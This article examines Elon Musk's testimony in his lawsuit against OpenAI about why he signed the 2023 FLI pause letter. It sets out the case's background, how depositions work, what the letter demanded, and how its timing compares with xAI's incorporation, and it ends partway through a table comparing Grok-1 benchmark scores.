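# Elon Musk's deposition testimony about signing the 2023 AI pause letter

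## The lawsuit and why a deposition matters in it

In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He incorporated his own AI company, xAI, the same month, which raises the question of why he signed. Lawyers for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and a competitor of xAI, questioned him under oath about the signature in a deposition in September 2025 and before a jury in April 2026.

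Musk gave the testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, a federal lawsuit he had brought in the Northern District of California against OpenAI, its leaders and its investor Microsoft. He was suing over what had become of the nonprofit he helped found. The pause letter had no direct part in the complaint, but OpenAI's lawyers brought it up because of what it might show about Musk.

### The founding of OpenAI and the split

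Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in the case, set out the early history in a January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (available on FindLaw), and treated it as undisputed except where she noted otherwise.

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They wanted "someone other than Google" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. They agreed that the technology should benefit the public, that they would seek to open-source it, and that nobody should run the organization for private gain. They wrote that safety "should be a first-class requirement". Musk and Altman became co-chairs. Musk gave about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent. OpenAI (2025) said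 in counterclaims it later filed against him that he had originally pledged $1 billion.

By 2017 the founders believed that AGI would cost more than donors would give. Sutskever wrote in an email that July that less than $10 billion of hardware could be enough, but that spending on it would have to grow exponentially every year. OpenAI (2024) published the email with its timeline of the dispute, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. A for-profit company could raise the money, but the founders fell out over who would control it. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, the post of chief executive and control of the board. His wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which the founders called a "B-corp") on September 15, 2017. The others refused his terms, and Sutskever warned Musk in an email about the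 risk of an "AGI dictatorship". Musk replied on September 20 that he had had enough. He said they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

Both sides cite documents to support their reading of these months. Musk's lawyers relied on Brockman's private notes from that November, in which Brockman worried about telling Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". OpenAI responded with longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), including notes of a September 2017 call in which Musk himself talked about moving to "something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp". The longer extracts weaken the picture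 of Musk as a defender of a pure nonprofit, but they don't dispel the worry Brockman recorded in his notes.

Musk next proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his electric car company, "as its cash cow". The others declined. Musk, who had told them that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure relative to Google, resigned from the board on February 20, 2018. He kept contributing to OpenAI's rent until September 2020.

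In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" subsidiary, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn returns up to a fixed limit, and anything beyond it would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI later testified that the limit was "north of $250 billion." It moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property into the for-profit side. How much Musk knew about this would matter a great deal later. Altman sent him a draft term sheet in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. On the day of the announcement, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. But Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the size of the cap or the transfer of assets. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, it agreed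 to invest $10 billion more.

### What Musk claimed and what OpenAI answered

Musk sued OpenAI twice. He filed the first suit in California state court on February 29, 2024, arguing that OpenAI's founding certificate, an email exchange with Altman and a blog post together formed a binding "Founding Agreement". He withdrew it on June 11, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. He filed the second suit in federal court in August 2024. At its broadest, it included antitrust, false advertising and racketeering claims, and xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI that Musk owns, joined as a plaintiff.

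The judge and the parties cut this down in stages. By late 2025 four claims against OpenAI remained in the first phase of the case, and OpenAI (2025), in its October motion for summary judgment, asked Gonzalez Rogers to reject all four without a trial. The positions, somewhat simplified, were these:

| Claim | Musk's case | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | He gave on the terms that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and stay open source, and OpenAI broke both | A donor has no standing to enforce such a trust, and a gift for general purposes creates none |
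| Fraud | Altman and Brockman assured him in 2017 and 2018 that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit while planning otherwise | They made no false statement of fact, he did not rely on what they told him, and he sued too late |
| Constructive fraud | OpenAI owed him a special duty of loyalty under the trust and breached it | No such relationship existed, and he sued too late |
| Unjust enrichment | OpenAI kept the benefit of his money after breaking an implied agreement | He never expected compensation for his gifts, and he sued too late |

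Gonzalez Rogers denied the motion on every count, mostly because the two sides' evidence conflicted and a judge may not settle such conflicts before trial. Just before the trial, Fortune (2026) reported that two of Musk's claims remained, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and that the jury would only advise the judge, who would make the final decision. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on the merits (Fortune, 2026).

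By March 2025, Altman was alleging that Musk wanted to slow down a competitor, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI and Musk agree to fast tracked trial over for-profit shift* (Tong and Nair, 2025). The following month, OpenAI filed counterclaims in the same case, accusing Musk of a campaign of harassment that ran from press attacks to a "sham" bid of $97.375 billion for its assets. It counted his support for the pause among the campaign's early steps, arguing that a pause would have stalled OpenAI while he built a rival. These are lawyers' allegations, and OpenAI based much of the filing on "information and belief", the usual wording for things a party believes but does not know first-hand. OpenAI's lawyers had to question Musk to get firmer evidence of his motives.

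### How a deposition works

In American civil cases, the parties do most of their fact-finding before trial, and the deposition is their main way of questioning people. Any party may depose any person, including the opposing party, usually without the judge's permission. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2024) allows lawyers to ask about any unprivileged matter that bears on a claim or defense, as long as the effort is proportionate to the case, even if the answers would not be admissible at trial. OpenAI had put Musk's reasons for backing a pause into its pleadings five months before his deposition, which gave its lawyers an obvious ground for asking about them.

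The opposing side's lawyers ask the questions. According to Justia's *Rule 30*, an officer, in practice usually a court reporter, puts the witness under oath and records the testimony, and the questioning then runs much as it would at trial. A judge is not normally present. The session is limited to one day of seven hours unless a court orders otherwise, according to Florida Justice's summary of the rule.

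In a deposition, unlike in a courtroom, a witness generally has to answer a question even if their lawyer objects, and a judge can decide later whether the answer counts. The lawyer must object concisely and without hinting at an answer, and may tell the witness not to answer only to protect a privilege, enforce a limit set by the court, or ask the court to halt or limit the questioning. Lawyers have reason to object often, because they lose any objection to a question's wording that they don't raise in time for the questioner to rephrase it. Objections to relevance usually survive until trial. Frequent objections in a transcript are therefore weak evidence that the questions were improper. An evasive answer counts as no answer, and the questioning side can ask the judge to compel a proper one.

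A deposition produces a transcript with numbered pages and lines, and often a video. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (2025), from the same lawsuit, is a good example. On October 1, 2025, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Sutskever about a 52-page memo that Sutskever had sent to OpenAI's independent directors. Molo first asked short factual questions, which Sutskever answered with "Yes" and "Correct." Once the facts were fixed, Molo asked why Sutskever had not sent the memo to the whole board. Lawyers like this order because the witness can no longer adjust the facts to suit the explanation.

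Rule 32 governs how a deposition may be used at trial. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, any party may use a deposition to contradict the witness who gave it or attack that witness's credibility. For most witnesses that is the main use, but when the witness is a party to the case, the opposing side may use the deposition "for any purpose". OpenAI could therefore offer Musk's answers to the jury as evidence whether or not he testified at trial or changed his story. Musk could not as freely use his own deposition in place of testifying, but if OpenAI offered only part of an answer, he could insist on the other parts that in fairness belonged with it. *Use of Depositions in Federal Court*, by Callaghan, Sackman and Kenney, gives two general conditions for using a deposition. The party it is used against must have been present, represented or on notice when it was taken, and the rules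 of evidence must allow the same words from a live witness.

Lawyers can use deposition transcripts before trial. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI quoted Musk's testimony that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled". This supported arguments that he wasn't relying on the promises made to him and that the time limit for suing had started to run. The limit for fraud was three years and Musk had filed in August 2024, so the claim would fail if he had discovered the alleged deceit, or should have, before August 2021. In reply, his lawyers cited other pages of the transcript, where he described agreeing to keep funding OpenAI once he understood that it would continue as a nonprofit, open-source project. Gonzalez Rogers held, in the order on FindLaw, that the "swindled" testimony did not conclusively establish what he knew at the time. An awkward deposition answer is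 strong evidence because the witness gave it under oath, but a court still weighs it with the other evidence.

### Why his motives mattered

None of the claims depended on whether advanced AI is dangerous or whether a pause in 2023 would have been wise. Musk also didn't need pure motives to win, because a competitor who sues for selfish reasons may still be right that a charity broke the terms of a gift.

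Musk's credibility did matter, though. His own deposition was part of the evidence that his donations came with conditions, and Gonzalez Rogers cited it when she found a real dispute on that point in the charitable trust claim. The question of timing turned on what he had known and suspected in particular years, and he was inevitably a leading witness on that. If jurors thought he had not been fully truthful about one episode from 2023, they might reasonably discount what he told them about 2017. His motive was also part of what the counterclaims alleged.

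AI safety mattered in the lawsuit because Musk had made it part of how he presented himself. In court, he described himself as a donor who had funded a safe, public-spirited laboratory and watched others turn it into a business. OpenAI described him as a rival using the courts to slow down a company he had failed to control. Its lawyers had reason to go through his safety record item by item, since signs that it bent toward his commercial interests would support OpenAI's account, while a sincere record would support his. At trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt challenged Musk's image as "the paladin of safety and regulation" and, as reported in Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that his meeting with President Obama was about AI safety.

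Musk tried and failed to keep xAI's own safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). On the morning of his third day of testimony, while the lawyers argued over how much the jury should hear about the dangers of AI, the judge pointed out to Musk's lawyers that despite these risks, their client was building a company "in the exact same space" (Fortune, 2026).

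## March 2023: what the pause letter asked and who signed it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, dated its roughly two-page pause letter March 22, 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. Whether Musk's signing the letter conflicts with his founding an AI company depends on exactly what FLI asked for and whom it asked.

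### The text

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) opened with the premise that AI able to compete with human intelligence could pose "profound risks to society and humanity". It said laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control. It warned of propaganda, the automation of jobs, machines that might replace people, and the loss of control over civilization. It also cited a recent OpenAI statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit how fast their use of computing power grew. The letter agreed and said, "That point is now."

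The letter's central request was that "all AI labs" immediately stop training, for at least six months, any system "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not define power. A lab cannot measure what a model can do until it has trained it, so a pause on training needs a measure that people can apply beforehand. FLI offered one on March 31, when it answered critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The FAQs called the total computation in a training run a good proxy and suggested that the pause could apply above some threshold, but gave no number. OpenAI had not published how much computation training GPT-4 took, so outsiders could only have estimated the threshold.

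Computation is also an imperfect proxy for ability, because better methods can achieve the same ability with less computation. In September 2023, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and FLI's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that a system as powerful as GPT-4 could in principle use vastly less hardware.

FLI asked for a pause of at least six months and named no condition for ending it. But it also wrote in the letter that laboratories should develop powerful systems only once people could be confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable, which is a much stricter test than waiting six months. In the FAQs, FLI accepted that the coordination it wanted would take longer than that. A signatory could reasonably have read the letter as a request for either a short pause or an open-ended one.

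The pause also had to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". FLI did not list the key actors or explain who would check compliance. Kahn (2023) pointed out this gap in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* on the day the news broke. Six months later, Tegmark gave Albergotti a partial answer. He said that few companies make the necessary chips and that the facilities that house them are large enough to detect from space, so governments could start by watching those.

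FLI demanded that everyone take part in the pause but did not say whether one laboratory should stop if another refused. It believed that the leading companies would like to pause but felt pressure from their competitors to carry on. If that was right, a single refusal could have been enough to keep the others going. If the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly, FLI wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". It did not say which governments should act, under what powers, or how long they should wait.

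FLI also wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It called for research to shift toward making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. It asked developers to help lawmakers create dedicated AI regulators, track highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, and set up auditing and certification. Its other proposals included watermarks for synthetic content, legal liability for harm caused by AI, public money for safety research, and institutions to deal with economic and political disruption.

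### Whom the pause would have stopped

The letter was not legally binding. Its signatories called on laboratories to pause training but made no promises about their own businesses. The request covered a signatory's own laboratory only as one of "all AI labs", and only if that laboratory was ready to train a system more powerful than GPT-4.

FLI wrote in the letter's FAQs that its call concerned "a very small pool of actors". It was not asking for a ban on AI research in general or on systems already on the market. A company with no model near GPT-4 could have spent the six months hiring researchers, buying chips, collecting data and training smaller models while complying with the letter. xAI, which Musk incorporated in March 2023, was in this position, so he could found it while asking OpenAI to wait without violating the letter's terms.

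In a blog post of March 30, *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, the Greek computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis (2023) argued that setting the letter's limit exactly at OpenAI's best product would mainly hold back OpenAI while other companies caught up, including many that employed the letter's signatories. He wrote that if the drafters had truly wanted to reduce the risks, they would have set the limit much lower. He added that they would also have asked for a longer pause, because no democracy could pass the regulations they wanted in six months.

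There is a safety argument for FLI's threshold. The letter was mostly about systems that nobody had built yet, and a lower threshold would have stopped work on kinds of models that people were already using. But the same threshold would also have suited a competitor that was starting from behind, so by itself it is poor evidence of anyone's motives.

FLI answered the catch-up objection as it applied to other countries, saying that six months was too short for them to draw level. That was probably right, but a company that is behind benefits from narrowing the gap even if it doesn't close it. The gain would have been at most six months of progress, and likely less, because OpenAI could still have improved and sold GPT-4 and done research for its next model, though it couldn't have trained it.

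### Who signed, and what they expected

FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several nonprofits. According to the FLI FAQs, the other signatories learned of it only when asked to sign. FLI gathered names privately at first. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper for an MIT course, says FLI had collected hundreds of signatures from researchers and people in industry before publication. Then somebody shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and pranksters or opponents added the names of people who had never signed. FLI tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list, including Musk's.

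Kahn counted more than 1,100 signatories on March 29. Two days later there were more than 1,800, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) copy of the letter lists 27,565 as of May 5, and by September the total had passed 30,000, according to FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI Development* (2023). Struckman and Kupiec reported over 50,000 within two months, which doesn't fit FLI's count from the same period. FLI's count is safer to use because FLI kept the list.

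Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, was the best-known AI scientist to sign. Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, signed too, as did the physicist John Hopfield. Signatories from business included Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both Skype and FLI. Like Musk, Emad Mostaque and Connor Leahy had AI companies. Mostaque ran Stability AI, known for generating images from text, and Leahy ran a smaller laboratory called Conjecture. FLI's list of prominent signatories includes three researchers from Google's DeepMind, but no executive of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Anthropic. Musk is fourth on the list, as "CEO of SpaceX, Tesla & Twitter", with no mention of xAI, which he did not announce until July.

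Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope that the large laboratories would stop for six months. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed expected it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". The signatories wanted to give cautious companies some cover, push regulators, or get the public's attention.

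The sample is small and self-selected, but it matters for judging Musk because it suggests that signing without expecting a pause was quite normal. Musk predicted at the time that the leading developers would "not heed this warning, but at least it was said". Tegmark later told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause either, and that he had mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. In March, however, FLI had called a pause by the competing companies its "central hope". FLI could have hoped for a pause without expecting one, but a reader of the letter in March would have had little reason to think that its organizer saw the main demand as out of reach.

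### Musk and FLI before 2023

Musk joined FLI's scientific advisory board in 2014, the year it was founded. That October he likened AI to "summoning the demon", a remark recalled in socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015). In January 2015 he took part in FLI's first conference, in Puerto Rico, and signed the open letter FLI circulated there, as did Stephen Hawking and dozens of AI researchers. The 2015 letter called for research into making AI robust and beneficial, but not for a halt to building it.

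A few days after FLI released that letter, Musk gave it $10 million for a research program. In the announcement, reproduced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015), he noted that leading researchers were calling AI safety important and said, "I agree with them". According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015), which Musk also advised, most of the money was for technical research on AI and the rest was for fields such as economics, law and ethics. Musk attended FLI's 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, which produced the AI principles that the pause letter cites, and in 2018 he signed FLI's pledge against autonomous weapons.

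This record makes it hard to argue that Musk became concerned about AI safety in 2023 because OpenAI had become a rival. But his fears had never kept him from building AI. He had already followed one public warning by starting a lab, when he co-founded OpenAI eleven months after signing the 2015 letter.

Musk's donations also raised questions about whether he had influenced the pause letter. Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, described the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as "funded and advised by Elon Musk". The Musk Foundation had given FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development is getting blasted by the very researchers it cites* called it the largest listed donor. That description is misleading because the programmer Vitalik Buterin made a far larger gift the same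 year, part of which FLI keeps as an endowment. Reuters corrected its own story to call the Musk Foundation a major donor, not the primary one. FLI's current *Finances* page calls Buterin its "largest donor by far", and FLI could probably have managed without Musk's money by 2023. The page also says that FLI takes no money from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it lists SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, among them.

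Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter, which matches the FAQs. Both statements come from FLI, which had an interest in making them. If they are accurate, Musk did not choose the threshold that would have left newcomers free to work, though he could still have signed because it suited him.

### Objections and replies

Some of the angriest criticism came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. The letter's first reference is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Three of its authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, publicly criticized the letter. In a post quoted by Kahn, Bender wrote that the harms were about the concentration of power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural environment, and had never been about "too powerful A.I." Mitchell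 told Reuters that the letter's priorities served FLI's supporters, and that ignoring harms already under way was a privilege some people didn't have. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whom FLI had also cited, said that AI could worsen dangers such as nuclear war and climate change without reaching human-level intelligence.

Tegmark replied that both short-term and long-term risks deserved attention. He said a citation meant only that FLI believed the researcher supported that particular sentence. In the FAQs, FLI listed discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power among the harms that concerned it, and pointed to its work on European AI law. That was a fair answer to the charge of indifference, but a weaker one to the complaint about priorities, because the letter's main demand would not have affected any system already in use.

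Other critics thought a pause was the wrong remedy. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning who ran an AI company, called it "a terrible idea" in comments that Kahn reported. He saw AI bringing benefits in education, health care and food, and argued that only governments could enforce a moratorium and that it would be bad policy for them to try. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, by contrast wanted an indefinite halt and thought FLI had asked for too little. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the laboratory Inflection AI, accused the organizers of "virtue signaling" and argued in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) that they had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

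People also questioned Musk's involvement. Dori-Hacohen told Reuters it was "pretty rich" for him to sign a letter that warned of propaganda, given reports that misinformation had risen on Twitter since he bought it. Others suspected a commercial motive. "I've seen people say, 'Elon Musk is trying to slow down the competition,'" Tegmark said in the same report. He called the idea "hilarious" and insisted that the letter was not about one company. He was speaking on March 31, more than three months before Musk announced xAI and about two years before OpenAI made the same allegation in its counterclaims. The suspicion therefore predated the lawsuit, but neither Tegmark nor the people he was answering could yet judge it against what later came out about xAI.

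### The response from laboratories and governments

No laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not commented when Kahn published his report, and Anthropic said only that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety. In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, and that OpenAI would not do so "for some time". For a while, then, OpenAI may have been doing part of what FLI wanted. But Altman was correcting a factual claim, and he offered no minimum period and no way to check.

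Six months after the letter, Axios reported that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead". On the letter's first anniversary, Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director in 2023, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies "have not paused" and if anything had sped up, investing heavily in the infrastructure to train still larger systems. Aguirre named no laboratory that had stopped, though FLI had good reason to publicize one.

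Governments did not impose the moratorium either, but they took up some of FLI's other requests. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from technology companies, which Aguirre told Axios were "not nearly up to the task". President Biden then ordered model developers to share safety test results with the government, Britain held an international summit on AI safety, and the European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act, which European lawmakers had begun work on well before the letter. In September 2026 Musk and Altman, opponents in the lawsuit, both backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development, according to Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*.

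## 2023: how xAI was formed around the time of the letter

Musk incorporated xAI on March 9, 2023, nearly three weeks before the pause letter became public. By then he had been talking to researchers for weeks about a laboratory to compete with OpenAI. He announced xAI in July, and it released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. Musk said that year that he would have paused AI if he could, and that he was building his own because a pause wasn't realistic. The credibility of that explanation depends partly on the order of events.

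### Recruitment and incorporation

Musk attacked OpenAI's approach within weeks of ChatGPT's release. On December 16, 2022, he tweeted that it was "deadly" to train AI to be "woke", which he equated with training it to lie. In February 2023, he complained that OpenAI had abandoned its original purpose as an open-source nonprofit and a counterweight to Google (Fortune, 2023).

On February 27, Jon Victor and Jessica Lessin of The Information reported that Musk had approached AI researchers "in recent weeks" about forming a lab to build an alternative to ChatGPT. Their sources were two people with direct knowledge of the effort and a third who had heard about the conversations. Musk was recruiting Igor Babuschkin to lead the work. Babuschkin had recently left Google's DeepMind and specialized in the kind of models that power chatbots. Victor and Lessin inferred from Musk's complaints that he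 wanted a chatbot with fewer restrictions on divisive subjects, but Babuschkin told them this was not Musk's objective. Musk had not confirmed any details.

Musk registered the company in Nevada as X.AI on March 9. ABS-CBN's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* (2023), an Agence France-Presse story, and Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* both took the date from the state filing. OpenAI's counterclaims give only the month. Musk was the only director, and the secretary was Jared Birchall, the wealth manager who had registered Musk's public benefit corporation in 2017. According to OpenAI, xAI was also a for-profit public benefit corporation.

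Musk was probably not just reserving a name with the filing, because he was already in talks to recruit people to do the work. The filing alone would be weak evidence of his plans, since incorporating a company takes little more than paperwork and he was using the letter X for other ventures at the time. He had recently merged Twitter into a new company called X Corp.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, five days after xAI's incorporation. In its counterclaims, OpenAI described the acclaim for ChatGPT and GPT-4 and said Musk "could not tolerate seeing such success" and set out to build a competitor. He may well have been reacting to ChatGPT, but he can't have founded xAI in response to GPT-4's public reception, which came later.

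### When Musk signed the letter

FLI dated the letter March 22, but it became news on March 29. Mathews (2023) wrote on March 30, in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam*, that the letter had been published the day before. A March 29 press release distributed by PR Newswire (2023) announced that hundreds of people had signed "today". Some must have signed earlier, because FLI had been gathering names privately under an embargo.

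The date of Musk's signature is unknown, but it very probably fell between March 14 and March 29. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) based its request on GPT-4, which OpenAI released on March 14. According to FLI, signatories who had not helped write the letter learned of it only when asked to sign. FLI could have shown Musk an early draft, and people in the field had long expected a model called GPT-4. But if Musk signed before he incorporated xAI, FLI must have approached him about two weeks before the date on the letter, with a request based on a model that was not yet out.

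Later accounts disagree about whether Musk signed the letter before or after xAI was incorporated. OpenAI said in its counterclaims that he backed the pause "days after" the incorporation. That order is right, but "days" makes the gap sound shorter than it was, since the letter is dated 13 days after the incorporation and was published 20 days after it. The Verge's live blog of the 2026 trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, put the signature "shortly before" the incorporation, which is almost certainly wrong given the Nevada filing.

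It is an easy mistake to make, because the news came out in a different order from the events:

| Event | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Musk approaches researchers about a new laboratory | By February 2023 | February 27 |
| Musk incorporates xAI | March 9 | April 14 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4 | March 14 | March 14 |
| Musk signs the pause letter | Probably March 14 to 29 | March 29 |
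| Musk or Twitter buys about 10,000 AI chips | Unknown | By April 12 |
| Musk announces xAI | July 12 | July 12 |
| xAI trains its prototype, Grok-0 | After July 12 | November 3 |
| xAI develops and launches Grok-1 | By November 3 | November 3 |

When the letter came out, the technology press had reported that Musk wanted to start a rival laboratory, but not that he had already incorporated a company. People debated the letter for about two weeks without knowing this.

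### What came out in April and May

Business Insider reported that Musk had recently bought about 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train large AI models, for a project at Twitter. Silicon Republic's *Musk could take on OpenAI with generative AI investment* covered the story on April 12, 2023. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project*, a source had told Business Insider that the purchase showed Musk was "committed", since Twitter would have had little other reason to spend so much on such chips. Twitter had also hired two former DeepMind researchers more than a month earlier, before the letter.

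DatacenterDynamics, which put the cost in the tens of millions of dollars, noted that it was unclear whether Musk had bought the chips himself or through Twitter. The reports said only that the purchase was made "recently," so it is also unclear whether it came before or after he signed the letter. The letter did not rule out buying chips, but Digital Trends reported that the purchase had some people wondering whether he had signed partly to slow others down while he caught up.

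Reporters found the Nevada filing on Friday, April 14. In a television interview that month, Musk confirmed that he was going to launch an AI company to rival Microsoft and Google, according to a later Blue Mountain Eagle article, *Elon Musk Had a Monumental Week*. The interview took place within weeks of the letter's publication, and the formal announcement came in July.

According to OpenAI's counterclaims, Musk's personal lawyer contacted the company a few weeks after the letter and demanded confidential internal documents. The lawyer presented the demand as a former donor's concern that Microsoft might be taking advantage of OpenAI. When OpenAI tried to attach the usual restrictions, the lawyer allegedly warned that it would "regret this conversation". OpenAI said that Musk was building a competitor "in secret" and never disclosed it, and that he attacked OpenAI on national television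 two weeks after getting access.

The television appearance was a CNBC interview in mid-May, in which Musk compared OpenAI to a group founded to save the Amazon rainforest that became a lumber company. He would have gained access to the documents two weeks earlier, around the start of May. By then both the filing and his plans were public, so OpenAI could have known that it was dealing with a competitor. That weakens the charge of secrecy, but it does not answer the complaint that he used his standing as a former donor to ask for sensitive documents while starting a rival company.

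### What Musk said about the pause and xAI

Musk spoke about the letter on June 16 at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris. "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," he said, adding that he had wanted to say "for the record" that there should be one (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). He also warned of a "potentially catastrophic outcome" if people were careless with AGI and repeated his call for strong regulation, though he thought a good outcome was most likely.

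Musk was probably telling the truth about his expectations, since he had already predicted in March that the leading developers would ignore the letter. Many others also doubted that it would work. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the problem one of collective action and thought the organizers had probably meant to start a conversation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had left Google that year to warn about the technology's dangers, objected that the research would happen in China instead.

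If Musk expected no pause, he can't have been counting on one to hold OpenAI back. But he also would have had no reason to think that signing would hurt him, since he could call for a pause and still build a competitor.

He gave a fuller explanation on July 12, the day he announced xAI, in a live audio discussion on Twitter with two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher. According to *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*, a CNBC report carried by NBC San Diego, Musk said he would "press pause" on really advanced AI if he could, but added, "It doesn't seem like that is realistic." He had therefore decided to "grow an AI in a good way".

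One can reasonably argue that if other laboratories will carry on regardless, one person staying out does little to reduce the danger, and someone who thinks he can build a safer system has a reason to try. But the argument depends on his system actually being safer. Anyone who wanted to enter the race for other reasons could also make it, since they too could point to the other laboratories.

Musk incorporated xAI before FLI published the letter, and had started recruiting before that, so the letter's failure can't have persuaded him to start the company. CNBC's account makes it sound as if he started xAI because he had learned that nobody would pause. His explanation works only if he had already decided by about February that a pause was unachievable. That is possible, and it fits what he said at VivaTech. But it would mean that he signed a public request for other laboratories to stop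 after he had decided to start his own.

Musk wanted an AI that was "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking". He thought this would be safer because a system trying to understand the universe would find a world with people more interesting than one without them. He preferred that approach to programming morality into AI directly. Someone would have to choose whose morality to use, he said, and a system with explicit moral rules might do the opposite of what they required, which he called the "inversion problem".

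He repeated the argument two days later in a second, longer discussion. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, summarized his view as the claim that a smarter AI would be less likely to wipe out humanity. The argument's weak point is the step from interest to care, since a scientist can be fascinated by an animal and still keep it in a cage. But Musk had been calling dishonest AI "deadly" since December 2022, so he did not invent his concern with truthfulness in July to justify a company he had already founded.

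In the same discussion, Musk said that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*). He was thus openly describing xAI as a commercial rival within three days of announcing it. This doesn't contradict his safety argument, since a safer AI would do little good if nobody used it.

His position on regulation is harder to reconcile with the letter. FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause. On July 12, Musk suggested that policymakers spend a few years learning about the technology before starting oversight, in consultation with industry. He also predicted that AI would be smarter than any human at anything within five or six years. By his own estimates, oversight would have started only shortly before the systems he feared arrived.

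### Grok-1 compared with GPT-4

xAI introduced Grok on November 3 to a limited number of users in the United States. It called the chatbot "a very early beta product" and the best it could do with two months of training. The model behind it was Grok-1. In xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), the company compared Grok-1 with other models on four standard tests and a mathematics exam:

| Test | What it measures | GPT-3.5 | Grok-1 | GPT-4 |
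|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | School mathematics word problems | 57.1% | 62.9% | 92.0% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 70.0% | 73.0% | 86.4% |
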